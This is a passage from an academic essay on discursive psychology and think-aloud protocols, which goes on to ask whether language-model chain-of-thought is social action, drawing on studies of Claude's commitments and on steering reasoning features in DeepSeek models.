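Much smaller word choices can also shift blame. Edwards and Potter examine a few seconds from a couple's first session with a counsellor. Connie has already said that her husband, Jimmy, walked out nearly two years earlier, and has complained about his jealousy. The counsellor asks how the marriage was before they moved.

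Connie says "Oh", pauses, and answers that to her, "all along right up to now", her marriage was "rock solid". Nobody speaks for almost a second. She repeats "Rock solid" and goes straight on to say that "We had arguments like everybody else had arguments", but that to her there were no major problems. She says that this is her way of thinking, but that Jimmy's is "very very different".

If the marriage was solid all along, a listener has to look outside it for the cause of Jimmy's departure, and Connie has already offered his jealousy. She also brings up the arguments before anyone asks. Jimmy is sitting beside her, and they have presumably disagreed about this before, so she can expect him to mention them. By saying that everybody has arguments, she presents them as part of an ordinary, solid marriage before he can use them as evidence that it wasn't solid.

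The conversation analyst Anita Pomerantz calls expressions such as "all along" and "everybody" *extreme case formulations*. People tend to use them to strengthen a claim that others may doubt. "To me" protects Connie's claim in a different way, because Jimmy can say that the marriage was unhappy for him but is in a poor position to say how it seemed to her.

He begins his reply with "being a jealous person", which responds to her earlier complaint. He then goes back further than she did, to when they first started dating, and says that "every single week we'd fight". He uses the word "fight" for what she called arguments. In his version they shared the trouble from the start, so his leaving looks much less sudden.

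If Connie had said, "We had our ups and downs, but we always came through", she might have been describing the same marriage. But she would have conceded the downs, and Jimmy could have presented his leaving as the last of them. If she had said, "It was fine until Jimmy got jealous", she would have accused him openly, in front of a counsellor who was trying not to take sides. Calling the marriage "rock solid" lets her hint that Jimmy was to blame without accusing him.

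Jimmy's reply is the best evidence for this reading. The counsellor had asked about the marriage, but he starts with his jealousy and then disputes her description of the arguments, as if he had heard himself blamed. Edwards and Potter go further and suggest that the couple exaggerate their disagreement to show the counsellor that they are stuck and need help. This is harder to establish from one extract, because a couple who really disagreed that strongly might talk the same way. Edwards and Potter call some of their remarks about the counsellor's wording "rather speculative" for much the same reason.

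### The uses of "I think"

Connie uses "my way of thinking" to mark a position as hers and set it against Jimmy's, more than to describe anything going on in her head. Early discursive psychologists were most interested in how speakers make a claim sound like an objective fact. More recent work, such as *Thinking out loud* (Horowitz and Kilby, 2019), a study of talk radio, examines verbs like "think", "know" and "imagine", which speakers usually use to present something as their own point of view.

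"I think" can soften a claim. When Dean told Inouye "I think I have a good memory", he was boasting, but less openly than if he had left out "I think". Someone who disagreed would be disputing his opinion, which is milder than catching him in a falsehood. Similarly, a speaker who says "It's on Tuesday, I think" gives the information and warns the listener not to rely on it too heavily.

"I think" can also mark commitment. When Dean told Nixon at the March meeting, "I think there is no doubt about the seriousness of the problem", he was giving the President his judgment as an adviser and standing behind it. Clinton was equally firm when he told the grand jury, "I do not think there is anything improper" about a man and a woman exchanging gifts. Listeners tell a firm "I think" from a tentative one partly by intonation and by where the words come in the sentence.

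People's use of "I think" also depends on the setting. Anne-Marie Simon-Vandenbergen reported in 2000 that the phrase occurred 61 times per 10,000 words in political interviews and 24 times in everyday conversation. This is more likely because interviewers ask politicians for their positions, and "I think" is a convenient way to introduce one, than because politicians are unusually unsure of themselves. The totals alone cannot confirm this, because they combine tentative and firm uses.

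Saying "I thought" can make a decision seem casual. Clinton said of his gifts to Lewinsky, "I just thought I ought to get up a few things" for her before she left town. He may well have had that thought, but mentioning it also made the gifts sound like a passing idea when the questioner was looking for a plan.

### True, sincere and unplanned accounts

An account can still be true and sincere. Connie's marriage may have been as solid as she said, even though she used that description to present Jimmy as the source of the trouble. The man who called immigration controls unfortunate may have meant it.

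An account need not be calculated. People manage blame and suspicion in ordinary conversation, usually with no time to plan. Edwards and Potter's vocabulary can obscure this. When they say that a couple's stories may be "exquisitely designed to display conflict", a reader will naturally take the design to be deliberate. Neisser admits that he does not know whether Dean deliberately changed his warning about the cancer when he retold it or had come to remember it that way, but this makes no difference to a discursive analysis. In either case, Dean told the senators that he had given Nixon a stronger warning than he really had, and the story made him look better.

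Discursive psychologists do not deny that people have thoughts or feelings behind their words. Brown and Reavey quote Edwards accepting that language is not the same as experience, feelings or knowledge, and Potter saying that the approach starts with what people do and will "bracket off issues of cognition". When the ethnomethodologist Jeff Coulter criticised their treatment of the mind, Potter and Edwards (2003) replied in *Rethinking cognition* that he had misread their position and at times reversed it. But at the end of their article on Dean and Lawson, they had also recommended that psychologists "let go of a commitment to mind" as something that exists before talk and explains it. This recommendation goes further than bracketing cognition, and memory researchers objected to it.

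## The argument against reading verbal protocols as descriptions of thought

John Dean testified months after the conversations he described, in public and with a great deal at stake. A verbal protocol seems much safer. Someone who works alone on a puzzle and says whatever comes to mind has nobody to blame and nothing to excuse. But the discursive argument covers this kind of talk too. It has three premises:

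1. People think aloud for someone, in a task that someone has set.
2. Anyone can describe a thing in indefinitely many ways, and speakers choose descriptions that suit what they are doing.
3. Researchers reach the contents of a mind only through such descriptions.

The conclusion is that researchers must analyse the talk in verbal protocols as action before they use it as evidence of thought. Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from linguists who study think-aloud sessions, and the other two premises come from Edwards, Potter and their colleagues.

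The argument is against a view of language that Potter and te Molder trace to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. Locke thought people use words both to communicate ideas to others and to record ideas for themselves. He thought communication often fails because a listener may attach a different idea to the same word, but that a private record could be perfect if the person always used the same word for the same idea. Researchers who collect verbal protocols hope for something close to this private record, with people voicing their thoughts as though nobody were listening.

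### Premise 1: people think aloud for someone

Ericsson and Simon tried to keep participants from addressing a listener. Sasaki (2003), in *Recipient Orientation in Verbal Report Protocols*, quotes their advice to arrange the session "to make clear that social interaction is not intended", with the experimenter sitting behind the participant, out of sight. Sasaki based her instructions on theirs and went further by leaving the room.

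Sasaki asked eight Japanese graduate students in Honolulu to say everything that came to mind while they completed a questionnaire about refusals in English. Each student worked alone in a small studio with a microphone. They could speak Japanese, English or a mixture, and were asked not to monitor their speech. In one item, a boss asks an employee to stay late on an evening when the employee has promised to have dinner with the family. The students rated two possible refusals from 0 (completely inappropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate).

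Six of the eight spoke to her anyway, and said things that someone thinking silently would have no reason to say. One noticed that the questionnaire had "Ok" in one place and "ok" in another, wondered aloud which was right, and added, "Tomomi-san, if you don't mind, please tell me about this later." She also suggested changing "salesman" to "salesperson" so that fewer people would take offence. Another student, wanting to return to an earlier item, said "please wait a second" and asked his absent listener to delete the next part if he was not allowed to go back. Others apologised for misreading a question, for saying "circle" instead of "check", and for making a noise.

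Japanese grammar gives further clues. A speaker can end a sentence in a plain form, *-da*, or a polite form, *-desu*. Sasaki cites linguists who found that people tend to use the plain form when talking to themselves and the polite form when addressing someone else. All seven students who spoke any Japanese used the polite form repeatedly. One, judging how to turn down a party invitation, settled on a rating of "around six" in the plain form. She then switched to the polite form to say that this should be good and that she would now check her answers. She ended the last remark with *-ne*, a particle that invites a listener's agreement.

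The listener may affect which language people think aloud in. In an earlier study by Robinson, who did not understand Japanese, Japanese learners of English could use either language, and all of them chose English. Some told her afterwards that they had been thinking partly in Japanese, in which case they had been translating for her. With Sasaki, who speaks both languages, five of the eight students chose Japanese. The comparison is loose, because the two studies differed in other ways. It also depends on what Robinson's participants later said about their own thinking, which is itself a verbal report.

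Ericsson and Simon have a good reply to much of this. Researchers can usually spot remarks to the experimenter and leave them out, and in Japanese the verb endings help. The rest may still record the person's thinking. A student who asks the researcher about the spelling of "Ok" can also be thinking about how to refuse a boss. In their 1998 reply to Smagorinsky, they argued that people can reproduce many everyday activities outside their usual social settings.

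Sasaki's recordings show why such remarks are hard to leave out. The student who rated the refusal to work late began in the polite form, saying that he would not say this and that it deserved perhaps a 1. He then switched to the plain form to say that people do not challenge a boss like that, especially in Japan, and that they tend not to bring family matters into work, though someone might if his wife was about to give birth. He ended in the polite form, saying that he would not bring up something like dinner. Cutting only the polite sentences would keep his reasons but remove the signs that he was explaining them to someone.

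Ericsson and Simon could answer that giving reasons does not count as thinking aloud in their theory. The questionnaire also encouraged students to give reasons, because for any rating below 7 they had to underline the inappropriate words or mark that something was missing. But Sasaki had not asked them to explain anything out loud. Instructions alone do not seem to stop people from explaining themselves, at least when they are judging other people's manners. Mental arithmetic gives people less to explain, and a remark like "carry the 2" is much harder to hear as a justification.

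Sasaki's sample limits what she can conclude. All but one of the students knew her personally, and most studied languages or linguistics and had some familiarity with the method. She suggests that the students might have said different things to a different listener, but she did not test this.

#### Thoughts that people leave out

Listeners may also affect what people leave unsaid. When the student asked about the spelling of "Ok", she said she had noticed it earlier but hadn't mentioned it. Sasaki thinks the student left it out because it had nothing to do with the task. If so, she had been deciding what was worth reporting, although her instructions were to say everything.

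Sasaki also describes a study in which relevant thoughts seem to have gone unspoken. Hauser had language learners think aloud as they read examples of how a language uses articles. Nothing they said suggested that they were looking for rules, but afterwards four said that they had been, and these four did better on the test than the others. Hauser concluded that people always select what to say, and that all thinking aloud therefore belongs with the explanations that Ericsson and Simon exclude. That conclusion goes too far, because a person who mentions only two of five thoughts has not made up either of them. But the study supports Duncker's warning about what a protocol leaves out.

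Both here and in the later *Concurrent think-aloud protocol as a socially situated construct*, Sasaki objects to treating protocols as "solely cognitive products", but does not want researchers to abandon the method. Some applied linguists who draw on discursive psychology go further. They object to treating language as a neutral means of access to thought and a protocol as something the participant produces alone.

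The evidence supports the premise that people address a listener when they think aloud, even when they are alone, but it does not show that every word is meant for that listener.

### Premise 2: speakers choose descriptions to suit what they are doing

Potter and Edwards (2003), in *Sociolinguistics, Cognitivism, and Discursive Psychology*, analyse a police interview in which a lot depends on the verb "clipped". The suspect was accused of starting a fight by punching someone on the head. He said that he had been dancing with a girl when "I've just clipped this boy's head", and that he had said sorry as he did it. The officer asked whether he meant by accident. The suspect said yes, he was not going to hit someone on the head on purpose.

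"Punched", "hit" and "clipped" could all refer to the same contact with the other man's head. "Clipped" makes the contact sound lighter and less deliberate, and so less like the start of a fight. The suspect could also have mentioned the time or what music was playing, which might have been equally true but would not have helped him answer the accusation.

Speakers also choose whether to describe their minds at all. Potter and Edwards recall a study by Wetherell and Potter of middle-class white New Zealanders who criticised minority groups. Some speakers described the groups vividly and presented their criticism as something others could confirm. They avoided presenting it as their own attitude, because a listener might then have called them racist.

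Descriptions of thinking can work in the same way. One of Sasaki's students stopped after the first item and said he had "totally misunderstood" it. The questionnaire gave two alternative replies, one below the other, and he had read them as part of a single conversation. He explained, "I thought this is conversation", and apologized. His "I thought" describes an earlier state of mind and also excuses a wrong rating.

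It is also very probably true. The two replies look like a conversation on the page, and he went back to make a correction. A statement can serve a social function and still accurately express an inner state. A patient who tells a doctor "it hurts when you press there" is asking the doctor to stop and also reporting a pain.

Researchers who study conversation disagree about whether they need to refer to such states. Potter and te Molder name Bob Sanders as someone who considers a cognitive level of analysis indispensable. The student's apology suggests one reason to agree with Sanders. The student's misreading explains both his apology and his correction, and an analyst who refuses to mention it will struggle to say why he changed his answer.

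Discursive psychologists can rightly reply that the apology would have sounded the same, and worked as well as an excuse, if he had been careless and invented the misreading. But this shows only that the wording cannot settle whether the excuse is true. To find out, a researcher needs other evidence, such as the layout of the questionnaire.

Potter and Edwards point out that people asked for their "thoughts" on a topic will usually offer claims and opinions, and are unlikely to describe fleeting images or the contents of short-term memory. A researcher who calls both kinds of thing "thoughts" may move from one to the other without noticing.

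Speakers also have more choice of wording in some reports than in others. A person stuck on a puzzle who suddenly sees the answer might say "I worked it out", "I guessed" or "it came to me". The first claims credit, and the second prepares the listener for a mistake. A person who says "315" halfway through a multiplication has far fewer alternatives. The premise therefore matters more for descriptions of how someone reached a result than for the intermediate results themselves.

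### Premise 3: researchers reach the mind only through descriptions

Psychologists use the word *script* for a person's knowledge of how a familiar kind of event usually goes. In a restaurant, for example, people sit down, order, eat and pay. Derek Edwards separates three things the word can refer to: a regular pattern in the world, such as what happens in restaurants; a cognitive structure in someone's memory; and a speaker's description of an event as routine.

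Suppose someone phones a restaurant to book a table for ten, and the employee says, "We normally take a deposit for large groups." The restaurant may really do this, and the employee may have a mental script for such calls. But saying "normally" also makes the deposit sound like a policy rather than a sign that the employee distrusts this caller. The caller could dispute the policy by replying, "You didn't ask for one last time." A psychologist who treats "normally" as evidence of a script in the employee's memory is relying on a word the employee had another reason to use.

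*The Softness of Hard Data* (Stokoe, Antaki and colleagues, 2026) argues that questionnaires and experiments often have this problem too, because researchers have to talk to people to obtain their numbers. In one study, psychologists were supposed to read out a quality-of-life questionnaire word for word, offering three answers to each question, but they often turned the three answers into a single yes/no question. In another, the staff of a telephone service recorded callers' ethnicity for official statistics and classed 86 per cent as "White European", a category that was not on the form.

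Even Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments involved more conversation than the published results suggest. An experimenter told participants to give someone else what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In the best-known result, 65 per cent went on to the highest level, 450 volts. Recordings of the sessions show that participants negotiated with the experimenter, who sometimes departed radically from his script. Participants also resisted in many ways that don't fit Milgram's two categories, obedient and defiant. Stokoe and colleagues think this evidence weakens the 65 per cent figure but doesn't overturn it.

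Small changes of wording can also alter what people say. In a trial in medical practices, researchers compared the questions "Is there anything else?" and "Is there something else?" at the start of consultations. Patients who heard "something" gave fuller answers and left with fewer unaddressed concerns. The trial supports discursive psychologists' claims about language, though it used ordinary experimental methods, randomly assigning the wording and counting the results.

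#### Evidence without descriptions

The premise is too strong, because researchers can learn about thinking without relying on people's descriptions of it. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 who forgets to carry the 3 will get 285 instead of 315 for 7 × 45, and a final answer of 735 instead of 765. A researcher who sees only the 735 can guess what went wrong. The guess becomes more convincing if many people who take longer over problems with a carry also make this kind of error.

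Eye movements can provide similar evidence. Suppose someone says they compared the prices of two products, but an eye tracker shows that they never looked at one of the prices. Unless they remembered it from earlier, their description is probably wrong. Recordings can also expose errors in what people say about past events, as the tapes of Nixon's conversations did with Dean's testimony. Brown and Reavey quote Neisser on why checking is even easier in the laboratory, where the experimenter knows what happened "because she staged it in the first place".

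Discursive psychologists can reply that researchers still have to interpret such measurements. A long pause may mean that a problem is hard, that the person is being careful or that their attention has wandered. The terms researchers use to interpret it, such as "planning" and "attention", come from everyday talk about minds. In their article on sociolinguistics, Potter and Edwards complain more broadly that cognitive psychologists mostly build the assumption of mental processes into their methods instead of testing it against alternatives.

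The reply does not rescue the word "only". A researcher may misinterpret a pause of four seconds, but the participant did not choose its length to avoid blame or please a listener. It can therefore count against a description in a way that a second description from the same person cannot. The defensible version of the premise is that researchers who have *nothing but* someone's words depend on descriptions that the speaker chose. (With a language model, they can also measure and alter the internal activity that produces the text.)

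Discursive psychologists themselves rely on recordings, and mostly insist that these be of natural conversation. Stokoe and colleagues value recordings because other researchers can examine the same data repeatedly. Brown and Reavey find this reliance awkward because Edwards and Potter had criticised Neisser for treating the Nixon transcripts as the final word. They cite Ashmore and colleagues, who call such faith in recordings "tape fetishism". Discursive psychologists can fairly reply that they use recordings to study conversation, which a tape does capture, rather than memory. But if a recording is good evidence of what people said, it is also good evidence of whether someone later misquoted them.

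### From the premises to the conclusion

With these corrections, the argument still supports asking three things before treating a protocol as evidence of thought: whom the speaker was addressing, what question or instruction prompted the words, and what the speaker was doing with them besides reporting thoughts. Ericsson and Simon already address part of this when they avoid leading questions and tell people not to explain themselves. Sasaki's study gives them reason to also check the resulting protocols for explanations.

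Protocols can be evidence of thought despite this argument, because a description can serve a purpose and still be reliable, and researchers can check it against what people do. What people say during a task often matches what they do next. In the card-sorting experiment, for example, participants put nearly every card where they had said they would. A discursive analysis can explain why they phrased their rules as they did, but the match is just as informative.

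### Setting the mind aside and explaining talk without it

Discursive psychologists have taken two positions on the mind. In the *agnostic* version, they make no claim about the thoughts behind talk. Potter and Edwards stress in the article on sociolinguistics that they do not claim "that nothing exists under the skull".

The other version *denies* that the mind explains talk. Edwards and Potter advise letting go of mind as an "independently knowable" explanation of talk. Taken literally, this means that people's thoughts do not explain what they say, or at least that nobody can know those thoughts apart from talk. Someone could also read it as advice about method only, which would bring it close to the agnostic version.

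The version that sets cognition aside gives a researcher no grounds for calling a protocol a bad description of thought, because that judgment requires a view about the thought. The version that denies cognition does supply such grounds, but it needs much more evidence. It has to explain, for example, why someone who forgets a carry in mental arithmetic says "735", and why damage to a person's memory changes what they can tell others about their past. Showing that the words also serve a purpose in conversation does not explain either.

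Unlike most psychologists who attacked the agnostic version, Jeff Coulter thought Edwards and Potter conceded too much to cognitive psychology. By setting mental processes aside, they left open the possibility that such processes exist, but he thought the notion itself was confused. He also read them as claiming that people create the mind through talk and reveal it in what they say, especially when they talk about mental matters.

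Potter and Edwards trace this misreading to a passage Coulter quoted, in which they summarised the social constructionist view that people produce minds and their properties through social life. They distanced themselves from that view a few lines later. They describe their own approach as epistemic, meaning that it concerns how people present something as known or real, not what exists. They also deny that they study only talk about mental states. Much of their work concerns descriptions such as "clipped", which a speaker can use to imply an intention, or the lack of one, without naming it.

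Potter and Edwards are less convincing on why they set the mind aside. Part of their reason is tactical. They wanted a debate with cognitive psychologists, and they thought they were unlikely to get one if they opened a book by saying that psychologists' favourite topics do not exist. This is a good reason not to argue that minds are unreal, but it doesn't show whether they are undecided or only being polite. They also say in their reply that their studies "cast doubt" on how cognitive psychologists arrive at mental entities in their research, which is a stronger claim than agnosticism requires.

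### Objections from memory researchers

Edwards, Potter and David Middleton made their case in *The Psychologist* in 1992, and several memory researchers published replies. Brown and Reavey describe the tone of the replies as ranging from "nonplussed to barely restrained fury". Roediger and Wheeler complained that the proposed model was so general that it excluded nothing. They also thought that a dictionary definition of "discursive", "rambling from one subject to another", fitted.

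Mahzarin Banaji raised a more serious objection, arguing that a hypothesis about memory needs "systematic, controlled observation yielding replicable results" and asking whether discourse analysis could provide it. If a couple argue about how often they fought ten years ago, an analyst can show how each partner assigns blame in their version. But without an independent record of the fights, the analyst cannot tell which partner remembers better, or whether either has forgotten anything.

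Stokoe and colleagues offer a partial answer. Controlled studies often contain uncontrolled conversations, like those in Milgram's laboratory, which psychologists seldom examine or report. Discursive researchers publish enough of the original talk for readers to check the analysis, and they look for practices that recur across many conversations. This shows that their work can be systematic, but it does not answer Banaji's point about memory. Stokoe and colleagues write that participants in their analyses "cannot be 'wrong'", since even an unusual turn is something to explain, not an error to discard. That is sensible when studying conversation, but a study of memory has to allow that people misremember.

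Alan Baddeley, a leading British memory researcher, suggested that the discursive psychologists were studying how groups interact rather than memory, and that remembering was a useful topic for getting people to interact. He called this "hardly a model of memory, but potentially a very interesting topic".

Brown and Reavey, who are sympathetic to discursive psychology, think Baddeley was partly right. People feel connected to their own past, and they draw on this feeling when they make sense of a conversation. They think a psychology of memory has to address this feeling, though they do not think it causes people to choose particular words, and they do not want to return to Baddeley's kind of model.

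Their own research also poses a problem for the premise about descriptions. They study how people remember distressing experiences, and reject the idea that survivors can choose among many possible versions of what happened. Survivors often feel "locked into" one very specific version. An outsider could still describe the event in indefinitely many ways, but that is little evidence of which descriptions the survivor can give.

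Brown and Reavey also think that discursive psychologists have kept the division they set out to remove. On their reading, Potter treats cognition either as something people do in talk or as something hidden in the head, and doesn't study the hidden part. Many cognitive scientists no longer divide cognition this way. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the *extended mind* hypothesis, which counts some activities outside the head as cognition. Other researchers study how people remember with the help of diaries and electronic devices. If thinking can take place partly on paper or in speech, researchers can treat talk as both action and thought.

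### Speaking as part of thinking

Peter Smagorinsky reached a similar view from the work of Lev Vygotsky, the Soviet psychologist who studied how children's thinking develops through their interactions with other people. On this *sociocultural* view, thinking is a social activity from the start, and speech is one of its tools. Smagorinsky also adopted the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin's idea of *addressivity*, that every utterance is directed to someone, even someone absent or imaginary.

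Sasaki describes a study in which Smagorinsky gave a school student named Doug a portable tape recorder and asked him to think aloud about his writing. They had little personal contact, but Doug often addressed Smagorinsky on the tapes and talked about himself differently than he did with his friends. Smagorinsky thought these remarks showed that Doug's thinking about his writing was bound up with the person he was telling about it, so he did not treat them as noise to remove from the data.

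The linguist Merrill Swain uses the word *languaging* for putting one's thoughts into words, alone or with others. Chun and Jang (2012), in *Dialogic Encounters with Early Readers through Mediated Think-Alouds*, applied the idea to four young readers who talked through texts with an interviewer. Chun and Jang treated the sessions as a way to help the children think about what they read, as well as to collect data. They also counted the interviewer as one of the producers of the talk.

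The sociocultural view agrees with discursive psychology that people speak to someone, but Smagorinsky and Swain differ from it in wanting to explain thinking, and they hold that speaking changes it. In their reply to Coulter, Potter and Edwards say that Coulter's description of a mind made through talk would fit other writers, including Vygotsky, better than it fits them. Ericsson and Simon excluded requests for reasons because of the changes such requests cause. Swain would expect those changes, and a teacher might ask for reasons precisely to bring them about.

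The Tower of Hanoi experiments support a limited form of the claim, that finding a reason can change someone's thinking, though saying it aloud may add nothing. Thinking aloud without explaining has a negligible effect on average, but it may still affect performance on a particular task. According to Sasaki, Russo and colleagues compared talking with silence on four tasks in 1989. Talking changed accuracy on two of them, but Ericsson and Simon's theory had predicted changes on the other two. Researchers who want to know how people solve a problem in silence therefore need a silent group for comparison, whatever the theory predicts. If they want to know how people solve it while talking, the recorded words may be part of the process they are studying.

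## Whether a language model's reasoning text can be social action

Sasaki's students were alone in the studio when they apologised for their mistakes, but most of them knew her and could expect her to listen to the recording. A language model that writes "Wait, that can't be right" partway through a sum has no such relationship with whoever may read it. Discursive psychologists developed their approach to study people, so anyone who applies it to chain-of-thought has to explain in what sense the text is social action.

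One could claim that the model takes part in a conversation as people do, and that others can hold it to what it writes. A more modest claim is that the text has the form of a human account because the model learned to write from human accounts. Readers may also shape the text, either because developers train the model on people's reactions or because the model fits its words to the person it is answering.

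Each claim needs its own evidence. If the model is a participant, its earlier statements should constrain what it later says and does, and it should withdraw claims it can no longer defend. Researchers who trace the text's form to human accounts would have to find the form of those accounts in the text, and ideally show that a model trained without them does not produce it. Researchers who claim that readers shape the text would have to show that changing the reader or the training reward changes the wording when the task stays the same.

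### Holding a model to what it has said

The philosopher Robert Brandom describes reasoning as a game in which people keep score on one another. Someone who asserts something takes on a *commitment*, and others may then work out what follows from it and ask for reasons. The speaker also needs *entitlement* to the claim, which they have as long as they can defend it. Suppose a man tells his flatmate that there is milk in the fridge, and she finds an empty carton. He is still committed to the claim, but he has lost his entitlement to it and should take it back.

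What a claim commits someone to depends on what else they accept. In one of Brandom's examples, someone who calls a raspberry red can usually conclude that it is ripe, but someone who calls a blackberry red should conclude that it is unripe. People can therefore be committed to consequences they have not noticed, and others can point these out.

Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied this standard to Claude Sonnet in November 2025. He asked the model whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude's answer favoured regulation over a ban. Its stated reasons were that adults should be free to choose their relationships and that AI companions can bring "genuine comfort" to isolated people. It also listed risks such as dependency.

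Muhammad then asked Claude to reconsider in harsher terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude called for stronger regulation but still opposed a ban, arguing that governments regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad objects that if companies are manipulating lonely people, those people's free choice is a weaker argument against a ban. Claude did not revise that argument or explain why the comparison with social media still held.

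Finally, Muhammad told Claude to suppose that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude acknowledged that this conflicted with its earlier answer and wrote that prohibition would become "more defensible". But it never wrote that its claim about comfort had been false, and it discussed what would follow "if the data showed" severe harm. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how someone ought to revise a view but did not clearly revise its own.

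This last result is weaker than it looks. Muhammad made up the studies for the sake of argument, and a careful person who knew of no such studies would also answer with an "if". Claude's claim about comfort could still be true given the new evidence, since something can comfort people in the evening and make them lonelier over a year.

Muhammad makes a better argument when he answers the objection that people also hedge and contradict themselves. People do so within a practice in which others can remind them of what they said and expect them to stick to any correction they make. He finds no comparable practice that binds Claude. Readers supply most of the continuity between its answers, and a user who starts a new conversation may well get the uncorrected answer again.

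Brandom's own theory suggests a reply. He thinks that commitments exist because people attribute them to one another, so a community might make models participants by starting to keep score of their commitments. Muhammad admits some discomfort with this reply, because courts, clinics and schools already use and criticise what models write. So far, however, people in these institutions mostly hold one another responsible. For example, judges warn lawyers who file documents citing cases that a model invented.

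Commitments are even less likely to appear in chain-of-thought than in the visible answers that Muhammad tested. A reasoning model often writes down an idea and drops it a line later, as people do when they think aloud, and readers would not treat this as breaking a commitment. Users also cannot hold a model to reasoning text that the company does not show them.

A reader can still learn from text that nobody takes responsibility for. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that taking someone's word for something depends on the speaker's respect for the listener as a partner in the conversation, and that people owe models no comparable respect in return. But someone can learn from a printer's display that the ink is low without taking the printer's word for it, as long as the display is reliable. Similarly, chain-of-thought could be good evidence of how a model reached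 an answer even if the model cannot make promises.

### Having something to lose

In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) argue that language models do not use language as people do. They draw on enactive cognitive science, which treats language as an activity of living bodies, and name three features of human language that they think models lack.

One difference between people and models is embodiment. When words are not enough, two people can draw on experiences they share, but a model has only text. The second is participation, meaning that people work out together what they mean. In ordinary conversation someone asks for clarification about every 84 seconds on average, and Birhane and McGann suggest that models seldom ask for it. The third is *precarity*, meaning that people can be harmed through their dealings with others. A person who says the wrong thing may lose a friend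 or a job, whereas "nothing is risked by ChatGPT".

Birhane and McGann illustrate all three with *algospeak*, the coded vocabulary that people use to get past automatic filters on social media, such as writing "unalive" when they want to talk about death. Users invent such words because the subject matters to them, and others understand because they share the experience. Birhane and McGann accept that a model could swap words if prompted, but doubt that it would do so from any need of its own to keep a conversation going.

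Precarity matters most here because it is close to what discursive psychologists call stake. Callers to a child protection helpline choose their words carefully because they could be disbelieved or blamed. If a model has nothing to lose, an analyst can't explain its wording that way.

Part of this case is out of date. Birhane and McGann describe models as cut off from the real world and passively responding to prompts, and their example of a conversation with ChatGPT dates from April 2023. Models now also work as *agents*, which run commands, read the results and continue without waiting for a person. This makes them more active, but it doesn't give them anything to lose.

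A stronger reply is that Birhane and McGann build their conclusion into their theory of language. Someone who prefers Brandom's theory will ask whether a model can take on and withdraw commitments, and may not care whether it has a body. Discursive psychologists also have little basis for requiring real fear or need, since they set speakers' inner states aside. Their analysis of Connie's "rock solid" marriage does not depend on how worried she felt.

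But Connie's stake was also public. Her husband and the counsellor could blame her for the separation, whatever she felt. When a model gives a bad answer, the people with something to lose are the user and the company that sells the model. Birhane and McGann similarly attribute the values in such an exchange to users and developers. They accept that engineers may one day build artificial participants in language, but they would not count fluent text as evidence of success. The case for treating today's models as participants is weak, so a discursive reading of chain-of-thought needs some other basis.

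### Text in the form of a conversation

Language models learn to write from human text, in much of which people explain themselves. In *Do large language models have a psychology?*, the sociologist Carrigan quotes reasoning by Google's Gemini models such as "The code is cursed, the test is cursed, and I am a fool." People who are stuck say such things to themselves and write them in novels and messages, so the training text presumably contains many examples. But Carrigan points out that imitation alone cannot explain why Gemini models write this way when the reasoning of Claude models often seems calm. Each company's training must somehow favour one style over another.

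Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, measured how much reasoning text resembles a conversation. They gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. Each reasoning model was closely related to an ordinary one. DeepSeek-R1, for example, shares a base model with DeepSeek-V3.

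Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four kinds of conversational behaviour in the text: questions followed by answers ("Why...? Because..."), shifts to a different idea or approach, conflicts between views ("No, actually..."), and attempts to reconcile those views ("So perhaps both are true if..."). Its counts agreed closely with a human rater's for conflicts (.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement) but less closely for questions and answers (.63).

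Reasoning models wrote in this way far more often than ordinary models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for the reasoning models' longer text. DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask and answer questions, 21 points more likely to shift perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile views. Between QwQ-32B and its ordinary counterpart, the gaps were 46, 38 and 34 points, and 29 points for conflicts. Ordinary models rarely did any of this, whatever their size. They mostly offered information and opinions, whereas the reasoning models also asked for them, agreed and disagreed.

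On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text included the correction "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." DeepSeek-V3's text on the same problem contained no corrections and ended with a wrong answer, described as "a reasonable estimate". DeepSeek-R1's text also contained more of the conversational behaviours on harder problems.

Kim and colleagues go further and describe the text as a "society of thought", an exchange between several simulated perspectives. They had Gemini divide each chain-of-thought into voices and rate the personality of each. When DeepSeek-R1 reworded the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", Gemini identified seven voices, including one that proposed phrases and one that objected to added meanings. To check the method, they removed the speakers' names from 1,196 real debates. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers correlated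 .86 with the actual number. This shows that Gemini can count speakers when there are several, but a model's text may still have only one, like a diary entry in which the writer argues both sides of a decision.

#### Changing the conversational feature

To test whether the conversational style affects accuracy, Kim and colleagues intervened on DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks down a model's activations into many features that each tend to respond to one kind of text. They chose one feature, out of 32,768, that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation such as "Oh!". About two thirds of the passages that activated it were conversational.

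They then had the model solve 1,024 problems in Countdown, a number game like the one that Wurgaft and colleagues gave to people. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, a player could write (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model solved 27.1 per cent without any intervention. When Kim and colleagues strengthened the feature as the model wrote, the model solved 54.8 per cent, and all four conversational behaviours became more common. When they pushed the feature in the opposite direction, the model solved 23.8 per cent, and all four behaviours became less common.

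The increase is large, but conversation may not have caused it. Strengthening a random conversational feature helped only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random feature of another kind, so most of the gain is specific to the surprise feature. Suppressing that feature also lowered the model's score by only about 3 points, though its text may have contained little conversation to begin with.

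A simpler explanation is that words like "Oh" and "Wait" lead the model to check its sums. When the feature was strengthened, the model checked its results against the target almost six more times per problem. In Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis, checking and similar strategies account for only about a fifth of the gain, but that estimate depends on how accurately Gemini counted those strategies.

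#### Rewarding accuracy alone

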